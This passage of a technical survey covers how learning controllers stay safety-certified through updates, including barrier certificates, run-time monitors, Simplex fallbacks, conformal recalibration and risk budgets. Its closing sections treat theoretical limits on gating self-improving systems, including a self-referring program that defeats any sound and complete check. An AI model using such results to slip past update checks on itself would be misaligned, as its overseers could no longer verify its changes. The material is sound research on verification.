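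Saving conflicts reduced the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds on 491 verification problems from the training of a Lyapunov certificate for spacecraft docking. The verifier solved all 491 problems with saved conflicts and 489 without them.

The proof that reusing saved conflicts is sound requires the network to be identical in both checks. Suppose one neuron receives x and another receives x + 0.1. The first can't be positive while the second is negative, so the verifier saves that combination as a conflict. If fine-tuning changes the second neuron's input to x − 0.1, the combination occurs at x = 0.05. A verifier that relied on the old conflict would skip this case and could approve an unsafe network.

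Conflicts can still make recertification faster after fine-tuning if the verifier collects them again from the new network. In the docking tests, the verifier split a region of inputs whenever it ran out of time and reused the conflicts from the whole region when checking its parts. This reuse happened while verifying a single network, so the time saved didn't depend on an earlier version.

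## Can a system stay certified while it learns during operation?

Reusing an old proof works best when updates are occasional. A system that learns while it operates may change its policy after every run, or many times a second, which leaves no time to recertify it between changes. It can stay certified if the proof depends on something that learning doesn't alter, such as a limit on the error in the model of the dynamics, or a simple backup controller that never learns. Some of the methods below offer such a proof. Others only find and correct failures, which can make a system safer but doesn't certify it.

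### Exploring only where safety is certified

A robot that doesn't know its dynamics exactly needs data to learn them, but trying random actions could make it crash. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues start with a small certified region and enlarge it as the robot learns.

They treat the dynamics as a known approximate model plus an unknown error. They estimate the error with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every state and action. The uncertainty is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. The robot also needs a Lyapunov function and an initial policy that is safe in some small region. It then repeats five steps:

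1. Adjust the policy to perform better under the current model, with a penalty for actions that might fail to lower the Lyapunov function.
2. Find the highest level c such that the Lyapunov function decreases from every state below c, even if the next state is the worst one in the model's confidence range. The states below c form the certified region.
3. Find the actions in this region that would keep the robot inside it, again in the worst case.
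4. Try the one whose outcome is most uncertain, using the current policy as a backup.
5. Add the measurement to the model.

To see how the region grows, suppose the next state in the running example is 0.9x plus an unknown error. The robot has measured zero error for |x| ≤ 0.4, and the engineers know that the error changes by at most 0.3 per unit of x. At x = 0.6, the error is then at most 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the next state is at most 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.6. From any point closer in, the system moves towards zero. The certified region therefore extends to 0.6, although the robot has no data beyond 0.4. If the robot explores up to 0.6 and still finds no error, the same calculation extends the certified region to 0.9.

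The result depends on the error changing by at most 0.3 per unit. If the error could actually change by 0.6 per unit, the system could jump from 0.6 to 0.66 and leave its supposedly certified region. None of the measurements below 0.4 would have revealed the mistake.

Berkenkamp and colleagues likewise assume limits on how sharply the dynamics and the policy can vary. They also assume that the model is *well calibrated*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, its confidence ranges contain the true next state for every state and action, after every update. Because a single δ covers all updates, the risk doesn't build up as the robot learns, as it can when each renewal relies on a new statistical test. If a policy update makes the certified region smaller, the robot can return to the previous policy, which is still safe. It can also keep using any certified policy until the next update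 is ready.

They tested the method on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to keep upright. The motor was too weak to recover once the pendulum leaned too far, and the initial model had the wrong mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown, the neural network policy performed much better than the initial one, and the pendulum had never fallen.

However, the theoretical confidence ranges were so wide that learning would have been slow, so Berkenkamp and colleagues used ranges of two standard deviations instead. These give high confidence at each state separately, but not across every state at once, so the experiment had a weaker guarantee than the theorem. The method also checks the Lyapunov condition on a grid, which limits it to systems with few dimensions.

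When the only unknowns are a few constants in the equations, the allowance for error can be simpler. In *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism*, Shangguan, Yang and colleagues (2025) shrink the safe set by an amount that falls to zero as the estimates of those constants converge.

### When observations contradict the model

In Berkenkamp and colleagues' theory, once an action is certified, it stays certified. This is correct if the model is well calibrated, but a gust of wind or a damaged rotor could make the model wrong. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) adds a check for such errors.

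They also use a Gaussian process, here to put a range on the unknown disturbance in each state. From these ranges they compute a reachability value, which gives them a safe set and a controller that steers away from danger as strongly as it can. Any learning algorithm may control the robot inside the safe set, and the safe controller takes over at the edge. Recomputing the safe set can take seconds or minutes, so the system needs a way to respond to surprises in the meantime:

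1. Compute the safe set and the safe controller from the current disturbance ranges.
2. Let the learning controller act inside the safe set.
3. After each measurement, update the probability that those ranges are correct.
4. If the probability falls below a threshold, hand control to the safe controller, even far from the edge. Return control when confidence recovers.
5. Recompute the safe set from all the data. It can grow if the ranges have narrowed and shrink if they have widened.

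Fisac and colleagues offer two ways to do the third step. The stronger one requires the ranges to be correct only along one level of the reachability value between the robot and danger, because the safe controller can then keep the robot from crossing that level. But computing the probability that the ranges are correct along that level requires checking many points jointly, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25 points.

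The faster method checks only whether the range is correct at the robot's current state. This provides little information about the states the robot will pass through as it retreats, so Fisac and colleagues describe it as a useful heuristic and not a global guarantee. The safe controller was also computed from the model now in doubt, so an earlier takeover is better.

They tested the framework on small quadrotors that learned to follow a vertical path between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 metres. In one test, the quadrotor started in mid-air with an untrained controller and learned to fly without crashing. In another, they switched on a fan that the model did not account for. The quadrotor backed away from the disturbed air when the check was on, but could hit the ground when it was off. The safety model had only two variables, altitude and vertical speed, which kept the reachability calculation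 manageable. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) is a more recent example of research on safe sets of this kind.

### Learning the barrier along with the policy

Berkenkamp and colleagues assume in their theory that someone supplies the Lyapunov function. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, present CRABS, an algorithm that learns the barrier function too. It starts with a policy that is safe but earns almost no reward, and with no data. It then repeats this loop:

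1. Collect data with a noisy version of the current policy. Before each action, sample several candidates and use one that the barrier function allows under every learned model of the dynamics. If there is none, use the current policy's own action.
2. Retrain a group of neural networks that predict the next state.
3. Retrain the barrier function for the current policy, searching for states where the step condition fails under any of the models.
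4. Improve the policy's reward, while training it to satisfy the step condition at the worst states found.

Luo and Ma build the start and separation conditions into the formula for the barrier function, so training can't break them. With the sign used here, where B ≤ 0 is the safe side, the formula is

B(x) = softplus(g(x) − g(x₀)) + P(x) − 1.

Here g is a neural network, x₀ is the starting state, and P is a hand-written function that is close to 0 in typical safe states and above 1 in every unsafe one. The softplus function is always positive and equals about 0.69 at zero. So whatever weights g has, B is about −0.31 at the start and positive at every unsafe state, and only the step condition has to be learned. Another term in the loss penalizes excluding states that the previous barrier function allowed, so the allowed region tends to grow.

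CRABS was tested on four simulated tasks with a pendulum or a pole on a cart. In three of them, the best rewards were close to the safety limit. One task, for example, rewarded swinging the pole as far as possible, with a safety limit of about 86 degrees from vertical. CRABS had no safety violations in four training runs on each task, while the four algorithms it was compared with had many, often hundreds. Even on the simple pendulum, earlier methods needed at least 80 unsafe runs, because they learn what is dangerous by experiencing it. However, Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm without safety constraints, earned higher rewards than CRABS on the two cart tasks.

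Luo and Ma also replaced the learned barrier with one they wrote by hand, which didn't necessarily meet the step condition. That version had many violations and earned low rewards.

The guarantee needs a calibrated model, one whose set of predicted next states always contains the true one. CRABS only approximates this, because its set consists of one prediction from each network, and the true next state will almost never match any of them exactly. If the predictions differ where the networks are uncertain, the worst one may still be pessimistic enough. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. The search for violations isn't exhaustive either, so a barrier function can pass it and still fail the step condition somewhere. The zero violations are therefore good experimental evidence on problems with two to four dimensions, but they aren't proven. Luo and Ma expect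 larger systems to need much more data before the learned dynamics are accurate enough.

### Checking only the states ahead

A full proof covers every state in a region, though a robot visits very few of them. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) instead verifies the certificate during operation, and only for states the system could reach soon.

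This can save a great deal of work. The grid that would take about 148 million checks in a six-dimensional version of the running example would take only a few dozen along a single path. Nobody knows the future path exactly, so the monitor has to check a somewhat larger set of states around it:

1. Observe the current state, and compute every state the system could reach within a fixed time, given the limits on its actions.
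2. If none of these states is unsafe, continue.
3. If some are, find the part of the certificate's boundary (where B = 0) that lies between the current state and the unsafe ones.
4. Verify the certificate's conditions on that part of the boundary and on neighbouring parts within reach.
5. If a condition fails anywhere, issue a warning and trigger a fail-safe, such as a backup controller.

The fourth step is fast because the certificate is a ReLU network. Such a network divides the state space into pieces and is linear on each one, so checking a piece only requires solving a set of linear inequalities.

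The look-ahead must also allow for the time the check takes. If the fail-safe needs a warning time h and the monitor observes the system every ε seconds, each check must cover the next h + 2ε seconds and finish within ε. Suppose that in the running example actions are limited to |u| ≤ 1, the fail-safe needs two steps' warning, and the monitor observes the system every step. The monitor then looks four steps ahead. From x = 0.5, the system can reach at most 0.9 in that time, so there is nothing to verify. From x = 0.7, it could reach 1.1, so the monitor must verify the certificate around its boundary at 0.8.

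Henzinger and colleagues prove that their monitor is sound if the predicted set contains the system's path, the verifier is correct and every check finishes on time. The monitor requires the limits on the policy's actions but not the policy itself, so developers don't have to rebuild it whenever the policy learns. They still need an accurate model of the dynamics.

The test simulated one satellite approaching another in orbit, with six state variables and a new action every 0.1 seconds. Verifying the whole certificate in advance took 50 seconds for a network with two layers of eight neurons and 253 seconds for one with four such layers. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, verification had not produced a result after two hours. The run-time monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when checking 200 steps (20 seconds) ahead. This is well within the 0.1 seconds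 available, but the soundness proof requires every check to finish in time, which an average doesn't establish. Checks take longest near the boundary of the safe set, where the monitor has the most pieces to verify and the system has the least time to spare.

The results also depended on how far ahead the monitor checked. On the largest network, which had failed verification in advance, it found a violation in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 40 steps ahead and in 181 at 200 steps. Some of the extra alarms will be for violations that the system would never have reached.

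After a failed check, the monitor's verdict stays negative for the rest of the run. Henzinger and colleagues note that the fail-safe may not react in time if the system is already close to leaving the safe set.

### Using violations as training data

A monitor can also help to correct the networks. Yu and colleagues use theirs when nobody has a model of the dynamics and engineers can only run the system, for example in a simulator. They repeat the following steps until the monitor finds no more violations:

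1. Run the system from many random initial states.
2. Record every state where the system is unsafe or the barrier function fails one of its conditions.
3. Retrain the policy and the barrier function on the recorded states. If the policy is already good, retrain only the barrier function.

The monitor uses two consecutive observations to estimate how fast B is changing. A second version is meant to give advance warning. It searches for the accelerations, within physical limits, that would lead to a violation soonest, and records the state if the predicted time to violation meets a user-chosen threshold.

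The first experiment used a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 other drones. For comparison, Yu and colleagues also retrained the policy with a simple monitor that recorded only unsafe states. The table shows averages over 50 new runs.

| Share of time | Before repair | Simple monitor | Policy and barrier monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone was outside the unsafe set | 93.99% | 96.61% | 99.13% |
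| B classified the drone's state as safe | 87.03% | not applicable | 100.00% |
| The step condition held | 45.38% | not applicable | 90.66% |

Monitoring the barrier function as well as the policy reduced the time in unsafe states from about 6% to 0.9%, while recording fewer states than the simple monitor (548 versus 878). A likely reason is that the barrier function can fail before the drone gets into danger, so the training data include states where a better action could still have helped.

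The repaired barrier function is still not a valid certificate, because its step condition failed more than 9% of the time. It also violates the separation condition. According to the first two rows of the table, the drone spent 0.87% of its time in unsafe states, yet B classified its state as safe all the time, so B must have classified some unsafe states as safe.

In the second experiment, a ship had to avoid 32 others on a river. The policy was already safe almost 100% of the time, but its barrier function met the conditions much less often. Yu and colleagues therefore kept the policy and retrained only the barrier function, using 15,000 monitored runs in a first round and 20,000 more in a second. Violations of the separation and step conditions became much rarer. The ship was no safer, because its policy hadn't changed, but engineers had a better barrier function for judging future behaviour.

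Repair of this kind is empirical because the monitor checks only the states that the system visits, and retraining on those states can introduce errors elsewhere. The estimated rate of change of B is also approximate. Testing on new runs cannot rule out failures either. If 50 runs have no violation, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of runs would have one. Yu and colleagues say that their method gives no guarantee and could in principle make a policy worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend it for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

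Collecting violations is also acceptable only where they do no harm, such as in a simulator, where a collision is a useful training example. On a real drone, engineers would have to rely on early warnings from the barrier function and on a backup that can act on them.

### Keeping a verified controller in reserve

The *Simplex architecture* provides such a backup. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple *baseline controller* that has been proved safe. A switching rule determines which one is in control. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) extends this design to a neural controller that keeps learning.

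The baseline controller can guarantee safety only if it takes over early enough. The states from which it can do so form its *recoverable region*, which is a safe set under the baseline controller. The switching rule looks one step ahead:

1. The neural controller proposes an action.
2. If the action would keep the system in the recoverable region, the system carries it out.
3. Otherwise, the baseline controller takes over before the system carries out the action.

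Phan and colleagues describe a rover whose baseline controller brakes as hard as possible. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is further away than that. Suppose the rover is moving at 4 m/s towards an obstacle 5 metres away and can brake at 2 m/s². The neural controller issues a command to accelerate at 2 m/s².

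- After 0.1 seconds, the rover would be moving at 4.2 m/s with 4.59 metres left. It would need 4.41 metres to stop, so the rule allows the action.
- After another 0.1 seconds, it would be moving at 4.4 m/s with 4.16 metres left, but would need 4.84 metres. The rule rejects the action, and the baseline controller stops the rover 18 centimetres short of the obstacle.

Like a safety filter, the rule checks every proposed action, so it stays valid however much developers retrain the neural controller. It depends only on the dynamics, the obstacles and the recoverable region of the baseline controller, which retraining doesn't change. But if worn brakes could slow the rover at only 1.8 m/s², it would need 4.9 metres to stop from 4.2 m/s and would hit the obstacle.

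In older versions of the architecture, the baseline controller usually stayed in control after a switch. Phan and colleagues retrain the neural controller while the baseline controller is in control. The neural controller continues to propose actions, a simulation predicts the result of each, and unrecoverable actions receive a large penalty. The neural controller gets control back when, for example, a simulation shows that it would not trigger the switching rule for some number of steps. Returning control at the wrong time can cause frequent switching but can't make the system unsafe, because the switching rule still checks every action.

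The choice of training data strongly affects whether a controller learns to avoid unsafe actions. Phan and colleagues trained neural controllers for a simulated pendulum in two ways. In one, the baseline controller's action replaced each unrecoverable action, and the neural controller learned from the replacement. In the other, the neural controller learned from its own rejected action, with a penalty. When tested from 1,000 random initial states, the controllers trained on replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did. This supports the worry that a filter can hide unsafe behaviour, since a policy that never experiences the consequences of its mistakes gets little training signal to avoid them.

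Many machines have no formula as simple as a braking distance. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) derive the switching rule from a barrier certificate for the baseline controller. They predict the certificate's value, B, one step ahead with a Taylor expansion and add a bound on the prediction's error. The baseline controller takes over if the result isn't safely below zero, or if the state is so close to the machine's operating limits that the error bound might not apply.

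They tested this on a detailed simulation of a small power grid, where the controller had to keep a solar inverter's voltage within 3% of its target. To see whether the rule switched too early, they used a controller that only raised the voltage. The rule switched after 127.4 steps on average, about three steps before the voltage would have left the safe range.

Damare and colleagues also searched 100,000 initial states for ones that would mislead the trained neural controller, and found five. All five led to unsafe voltages when the neural controller acted alone, and none did with the switching rule. After retraining for 70 steps in total while the baseline controller was in charge, the neural controller was safe from all five by itself. After 40 steps, it still failed from some of them. The same five states had triggered the retraining, so the result doesn't show how the controller would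 handle new ones.

Unlike Phan and colleagues, Damare and colleagues included the baseline controller's actions in the retraining data, along with the penalized action that had caused the switch. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), an extended version of the work, describes this as preferable because it takes less computation, with no need to simulate what the neural controller would have done. The switching rule still needs a model of the dynamics. They proved the rule correct for known dynamics without noise and left uncertain systems to later work.

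## Do statistical guarantees survive updates that change the data and keep coming?

The Simplex switching rule needs a model of the dynamics and a backup controller with a safety proof. Engineers who lack both often rely on a statistical guarantee, an upper bound on the failure rate calculated from many runs of the system. Updates can undermine this guarantee because a new policy produces different data from those runs, and because a small chance of error at each update adds up.

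### Guarantees drawn from samples

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to set a limit that its next error will probably stay within. Suppose engineers run a system 99 times, record the largest error their model makes in each run, and take the 90th smallest of these as the limit. The largest error in the next run is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of staying within the limit. A safety filter can then use the limit as its allowance for model error.

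This works for any distribution of errors, but the 90% is an average over possible sets of calibration runs, and an unlucky set gives a limit that is too low. A more cautious formula gives 95% confidence that the limit covers at least 90% of new runs. With 200 calibration runs, it sets the limit at the 198th smallest error instead of the 181st.

The *scenario approach* bounds the chance that a new case will break a solution fitted to earlier ones. Rickard and colleagues use it for certificates they fit to recorded trajectories. Their algorithm identifies a *compression set*, a subset of the trajectories that on its own would have produced the same certificate. If 10 of 1,000 trajectories are enough, there is roughly a 1% chance that a new trajectory would have changed the certificate. The formal bound is higher because it has to hold with high confidence.

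Both methods assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Strictly, the cases must be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. A policy update partway through usually breaks this assumption.

### How a filter can invalidate its own calibration

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem for self-driving cars. Engineers measure how far pedestrians stray from their predicted paths and use the result to decide how much room the car should leave. This changes how the car drives, and pedestrians react to the change, so the old measurements no longer describe them.

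The same problem can arise when no other agents are present. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a correctly calibrated filter makes a safe system fail in every run. The state x starts between 0 and 1 and must not fall below zero. In the engineers' model, x changes at a rate equal to the control input u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so every control input moves the system in the wrong direction.

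1. The old policy always uses u = −0.3. The real system moves right, away from danger, so every run is safe.
2. The gap between the predicted and true rates is (2 + x) times the size of u. In 90% of two-second runs it stays below 1.34, so the engineers set the filter's allowance to 1.34.
3. To tolerate an error that large, the filter requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x, which is 0.84 or more for every starting state.
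4. Pushes this strong produce errors above 2.5, far outside the allowance. They also drive the real system left, and it crosses zero within 0.75 seconds.

A model that gets the direction of every action wrong is an extreme case. But model errors often grow with the size of the action, and a filter may output larger actions when given a larger allowance.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) provides experimental evidence of the problem by comparing several ways of changing a robot's policy after a calibrated alarm goes off. Steering the robot back towards past safe data produced an error rate close to the promised one. Tightening the tolerance did not reduce errors much with the alternatives, probably because those methods led the robot to different states and actions.

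### Recalibrating after every update

The obvious fix is to collect new runs under the updated policy. This gives a valid limit for that policy, but engineers have to run the policy before they have a guarantee for it. If they then adjust the filter's margin to match the new limit, they change the policy again.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues break the circle by allowing for the next change in advance. Let r be the margin in use and q the error limit measured while using it. Suppose that changing the margin to r′ can raise the model error in any run by at most κ·|r′ − r|. The new margin is then valid if

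r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|.

For example, with r = 2, q = 1 and κ = 0.3, the smallest valid r′ is about 1.23, because 1 + 0.3 × 0.77 = 1.23. Setting r′ = 1 would not account for the effect of the change. The engineers collect new runs with a margin of 1.23 and repeat the calculation. For each round, they can be confident at level 1 − δ that at least a share 1 − α of new runs will be safe. If κ is below 1/3, the margin also converges, apart from sampling error.

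Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested this in a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, where the margin was supposed to cover the model error in 90% of runs. Calibrating once covered it in 66.8% of runs, recalibrating without the allowance for change in 87.2%, and their method in 99.8%. All three kept the system safe in every run, including the two that missed the 90% target. In their pedestrian simulation, coverage fell to almost zero with a single calibration. It also fell to almost zero in the early rounds of recalibrating without the allowance, but recovered once the margin had settled.

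The weak point is κ. The engineers can derive it from limits on how sharply the dynamics and the policy can vary, but the resulting bound grows exponentially with the length of a run. If they estimate κ from data instead, the guarantee also depends on that estimate.

### Limiting how far a policy may move

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe old policy to decide how far a new policy may depart from it. The method is for policies that choose actions at random with known probabilities, as language models choose words.

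Suppose the old policy takes action A 90% of the time and action B 10%, while the new one takes A 20% of the time and B 80%. B is now eight times as common, so each past outcome of B counts eight times in an estimate of the new policy's failure rate. If A fails in 1% of cases and B in 10%, the old policy fails in 1.9% of cases and the new one would fail in 8.2%.

If the engineers tolerate a failure rate of only 5%, they can cap each action's new probability at β times its old probability, then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. With β = 1.6, A keeps its 0.2 and B drops from 0.8 to 0.16. After rescaling, the policy takes B 44% of the time and fails in 5% of cases. In practice nobody knows the true failure rates, so the method starts with a small β and increases it while the estimated failure rate, plus an allowance for the next case, stays within the tolerance.

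Prinster and colleagues prove that the average failure rate is at most the tolerance plus a term for how much β depends on any single calibration case. This is an average over situations, so the policy could fail much more often in some of them. The proof assumes that the situations don't change with the policy. That is reasonable for a model answering unrelated questions, but a robot's actions determine which states it faces next. The method can't evaluate a change to a deterministic policy such as u = −x, because the old data contain no examples of the new actions.

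In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences in a synthetic test modelled on biomolecular design. Without the cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Tolerances above 60% gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations. A tolerance that high may be acceptable when a failure only wastes an evaluation, but not when it is a collision. Prinster and colleagues also had to approximate the weights that the proof requires, because exact computation takes too long.

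### Correcting the margin after each error

*Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, needs no assumption about how the data change. In a simple version with a target miss rate of 10%, the margin rises by 0.09 after every miss (a run whose error exceeds the margin) and falls by 0.01 after every other run. Over 1,000 runs with M misses, the margin changes by a total of 0.09M − 0.01(1,000 − M) = 0.1M − 10. If it ends within 1 of where it started, M must be between 90 and 110.

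The average miss rate therefore stays close to 10%, however often the policy changes. But the method doesn't control the risk in any particular run. Misses may cluster just after each update, while the margin still suits the old policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues note that adaptive methods generally don't provide a probabilistic guarantee for control. Such methods are better suited to errors that do little harm individually, such as a slightly wrong forecast.

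### How small errors add up

A guarantee that is valid for each update can still be weak over a long series of updates. If a check has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each of 100 updates, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The maze experiment had 20 rounds with δ = 5%, so its theoretical guarantee holds with 95% confidence for each round but, by the same calculation, with only about 36% for all 20 together.

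Engineers can limit the total risk by giving each update a share of a fixed *risk budget*. For 100 planned updates, they can divide a 5% budget equally and allow 0.05% for each. If the updates may go on forever, the shares have to shrink. Allowing 3.04%/n² for the nth update keeps the total at 5%, because the sum of 1/n² over all n is π²/6, or about 1.645. But this allows only about 0.0003% for the hundredth update.

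How much testing that takes depends on whether engineers test each new version directly or use an automatic classifier to judge every update. If they test each version, they approve it only if it completes a set of fresh runs without failing. If they use a classifier, they first measure how often it approves bad updates. The table assumes that a version is acceptable if it fails in less than 1% of runs, and that engineers want 95% confidence in the classifier's error rate.

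| Update | Allowed chance of a wrong approval | Failure-free runs to test the version directly | Bad updates the classifier must reject without a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3% | 350 | 98 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 810 | 9,900 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 1,260 | 990,000 |

The number of runs needed for direct testing grows slowly because each additional run makes a bad version less likely to pass. The number of examples needed to measure a classifier's rare errors grows roughly in proportion to n². A team could plausibly run a simulator 1,260 times, but it is unlikely to have almost a million realistic bad updates.

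A version that fails in just under 1% of runs can still pass the direct test. If the 5% budget has to cover accidents as well as wrong approvals, the acceptable failure rate must be lower, and direct testing then takes about as much work as measuring the classifier.

Certified parameter regions and the confidence ranges of Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid these drawbacks because one guarantee covers many updates. But if that guarantee is wrong, it can be wrong about every update it covers.

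### Can total risk stay bounded while improvements continue?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, studies a system that keeps proposing changes to itself and a *gate* that accepts or rejects them. Let δₙ be the chance that the gate accepts the nth change if it is unsafe, and tₙ the chance if it is safe. Scrivens wants the δₙ to have a finite sum, so that total risk is bounded, and the tₙ to have an infinite sum, so that the gate never stops accepting safe changes.

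Scrivens proves that a gate based on a classifier can't achieve both under three assumptions:

- Safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any features that a safe change might have could also belong to an unsafe one.
- The distributions of safe and unsafe changes stay the same over time, and the difference between them is limited.
- δₙ shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by nᵖ, for some p above 1. The 1/n² budget does this.

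With this much overlap, making the gate stricter on unsafe changes also makes it reject more safe ones. The proof shows that tₙ ≤ C·δₙ^β, where C and β depend on the overlap and on p. For the 1/n² budget, β can be more than 1/2, so tₙ shrinks faster than 1/n and has a finite sum.

Suppose the classifier gives each change a score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. A gate that accepts 1% of unsafe changes can then accept at most 9% of safe ones. At the hundredth update, the error budget allows the gate to accept only 0.0003% of unsafe changes, so it can accept only about 0.02% of safe ones.

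The third assumption matters because some budgets, such as one proportional to 1/(n·ln²n), shrink more slowly and still have a finite sum. Scrivens acknowledges that with such a budget, the best classifier may keep accepting good changes forever. So bounded risk and endless acceptance can be compatible, even for classifiers, though the good changes would become very rare.

Scrivens calculates that over a million updates, with the δₙ adding up to 1, the same classifier could accept about 87 good changes. A proof-based gate that accepts half of the good changes would accept 500,000. The gap is much smaller with a better classifier. If the two curves are four standard deviations apart instead of one, the same formula gives about 226,000. But Scrivens reports separations below 0.1 in three physical systems, so a classifier that good may be hard to build.

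Engineers could also collect more evidence about each change. Averaging the scores from 16 independent tests increases a separation from one standard deviation to four. With about 21 such tests, the gate could accept half of the safe changes at the hundredth update while staying within the budget. A gate that runs more tests as the series goes on therefore violates the second assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. More tests don't help, though, if they all miss the same unsafe behaviour.

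### Why a proof can escape this limit

A sound proof-based gate has δₙ = 0 at every step, so it uses none of the risk budget. In Scrivens's example, the gate accepts a change if the new weights are within a distance m/L of the originals. Here m is the original controller's distance from the nearest obstacle, and L is an upper bound on how far its path can move per unit of change in the weights. A controller that passes this test can't hit an obstacle in any scenario the proof covers.

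The theorem does not apply to the gate because some safe changes lie in a region of weights that contains no unsafe ones, which violates the overlap assumption. A classifier that measured the distance from the original weights could use the same region. The important difference is whether someone has proved that a region contains no unsafe changes.

The gate can accept changes forever, but only if the weights stay within a fixed distance of their original values, so the controller can never become better than the best one in that region. To go further, engineers have to certify a new region around an updated controller. For a language model with seven billion parameters, Scrivens's analytical bounds allow only about 2.3 training steps of a small adapter.

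In an experiment on GPT-2, a much smaller language model, Scrivens counted a change as safe if it kept the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts text, below twice its original value. All 50 sampled changes inside the region passed. The experiment shows how such a gate would work, but it doesn't prove that every change in the region is safe, because Scrivens estimated L from samples. It also doesn't prove that the model would refuse harmful requests, which perplexity doesn't measure.

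### Why no automatic check is perfect

Scrivens's theorem is about statistical overlap. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit, which applies even to checks with unlimited data. They consider programs with no limit on running time and a check that must always finish. They call one program better than another if it outputs 1 where the other outputs 0.

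Suppose the old program outputs 0. A standard theorem in computability theory makes it possible to write a new program that runs the check on its own code and then does the opposite of what would justify the verdict:

- If the check approves the new program, it outputs 0. It is no better than the old one, so the approval was wrong.
- If the check rejects the new program, it outputs 1. It is better than the old one, so the rejection was wrong.

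Therefore, no check that always finishes can be both sound and *complete*, where complete means that it approves every real improvement. Moser and colleagues show that random choices don't help, even if the check is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Hiding the check makes it harder for an attacker to write the troublesome program, but the program still exists. The theorem doesn't cover checks that involve human judgement.

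A check can still be sound if it is allowed to reject good updates. For example, it can require a proof of improvement with every update, though Moser and colleagues show that it will then miss infinitely many real improvements. Verifiers for barrier certificates likewise reject any certificate they can't prove in time, even if it is valid. The self-referring program doesn't threaten these verifiers, because a neural network policy does a fixed amount of calculation at each step, too little to run its own verifier. The theorem matters more for AI agents that write and run code.

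Moser and colleagues recover both properties by limiting how long each program may run, how many updates the check considers, and how long each update may take to generate. The check can then test every candidate. The self-referring program no longer works, because running the whole check would exceed its time limit.

However, the check now measures improvement only within the time limit, so repeated updates can raise the score while leaving the program able to solve fewer tasks. Suppose a program solves ten tasks correctly but too slowly, so it scores 0 out of 10. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task to score, but unable to solve another. After five updates, the score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 10 to 5. The check was right about the score every time. A test with a longer time limit would reveal the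 loss after the first update, so Moser and colleagues recommend running one from time to time.

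## What does staying certified cost in performance?

A sound check is conservative, so it rejects some safe updates. A safety filter is also conservative and blocks some safe actions, so the machine moves more slowly or keeps further from obstacles than it needs to. Some of this conservatism allows for things that engineers don't know, such as the strength of the wind. Loose bounds and planning for worst cases that rarely occur add to it.

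### An allowance for an unknown push

Suppose the system in the running example is a robot, with B(x) = |x| − 0.8 and λ = 0.9. At x = 0.7, the filter lets it advance to at most 0.71.

Now suppose gusts can push the robot by up to 0.05 per step in either direction. The next position must be at most 0.71 even after the worst gust, so the filter can aim for 0.66 at most, and the robot has to retreat. If measurements later show that the push never exceeds 0.01, the filter can aim for 0.70, and the robot may hold still.

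The performance loss adds up over many steps. If the policy always moves as far right as the filter allows and no gust comes, the robot settles at x = 0.8 − 10D, where D is the largest possible push. That is 0.7 for D = 0.01 but only 0.3 for D = 0.05, although the certificate classifies everything up to 0.8 as safe.

The factor of ten comes from λ. The robot settles at 0.8 − D/(1 − λ). With D = 0.05, it could reach 0.7 if λ were 0.5, and 0.75 if λ were 0. In a filter, λ = 0 only requires the next state to be in the safe set. A smaller λ lets the robot approach the edge faster. That works for this robot because it has no momentum, but a heavy vehicle has to start braking earlier.

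An allowance can also be too large for any action to satisfy. *Physical AI* warns that a barrier condition can become infeasible when the machine's actions are limited or when two barriers conflict, and that no controller can withstand unspecified uncertainty of arbitrary size. In the example, once D exceeds 0.08, the filter permits no action even at x = 0, the point farthest from danger, because the step condition requires the robot to stay within 0.08 of zero. Setting λ = 0 solves this problem up to D = 0.1, the most that a motor limited to |u| ≤ 1 can counteract in one step.

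### Rare worst cases and loose bounds

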